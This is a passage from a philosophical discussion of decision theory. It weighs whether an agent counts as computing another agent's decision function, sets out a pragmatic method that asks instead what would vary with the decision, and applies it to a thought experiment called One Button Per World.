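But *q* is a probability about how agent 2 would behave, not about whether it "really" computes the agent's function. If MacAskill and Oesterheld are right, there may be no fact about whether it does. The pragmatic method works because it replaces this disputed question with one about what would vary with the decision. The method also allows agents that differ in their ability to find mappings to reach different decisions in the same situation, which its author accepts.

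One Button Per World is harder to treat this way. Nobody can run trials on an agent in a world that may not exist. Even a complete description of how that agent behaves would not settle whether it counts as an instance, and so whether pressing the button is worth 1 or −24.5.
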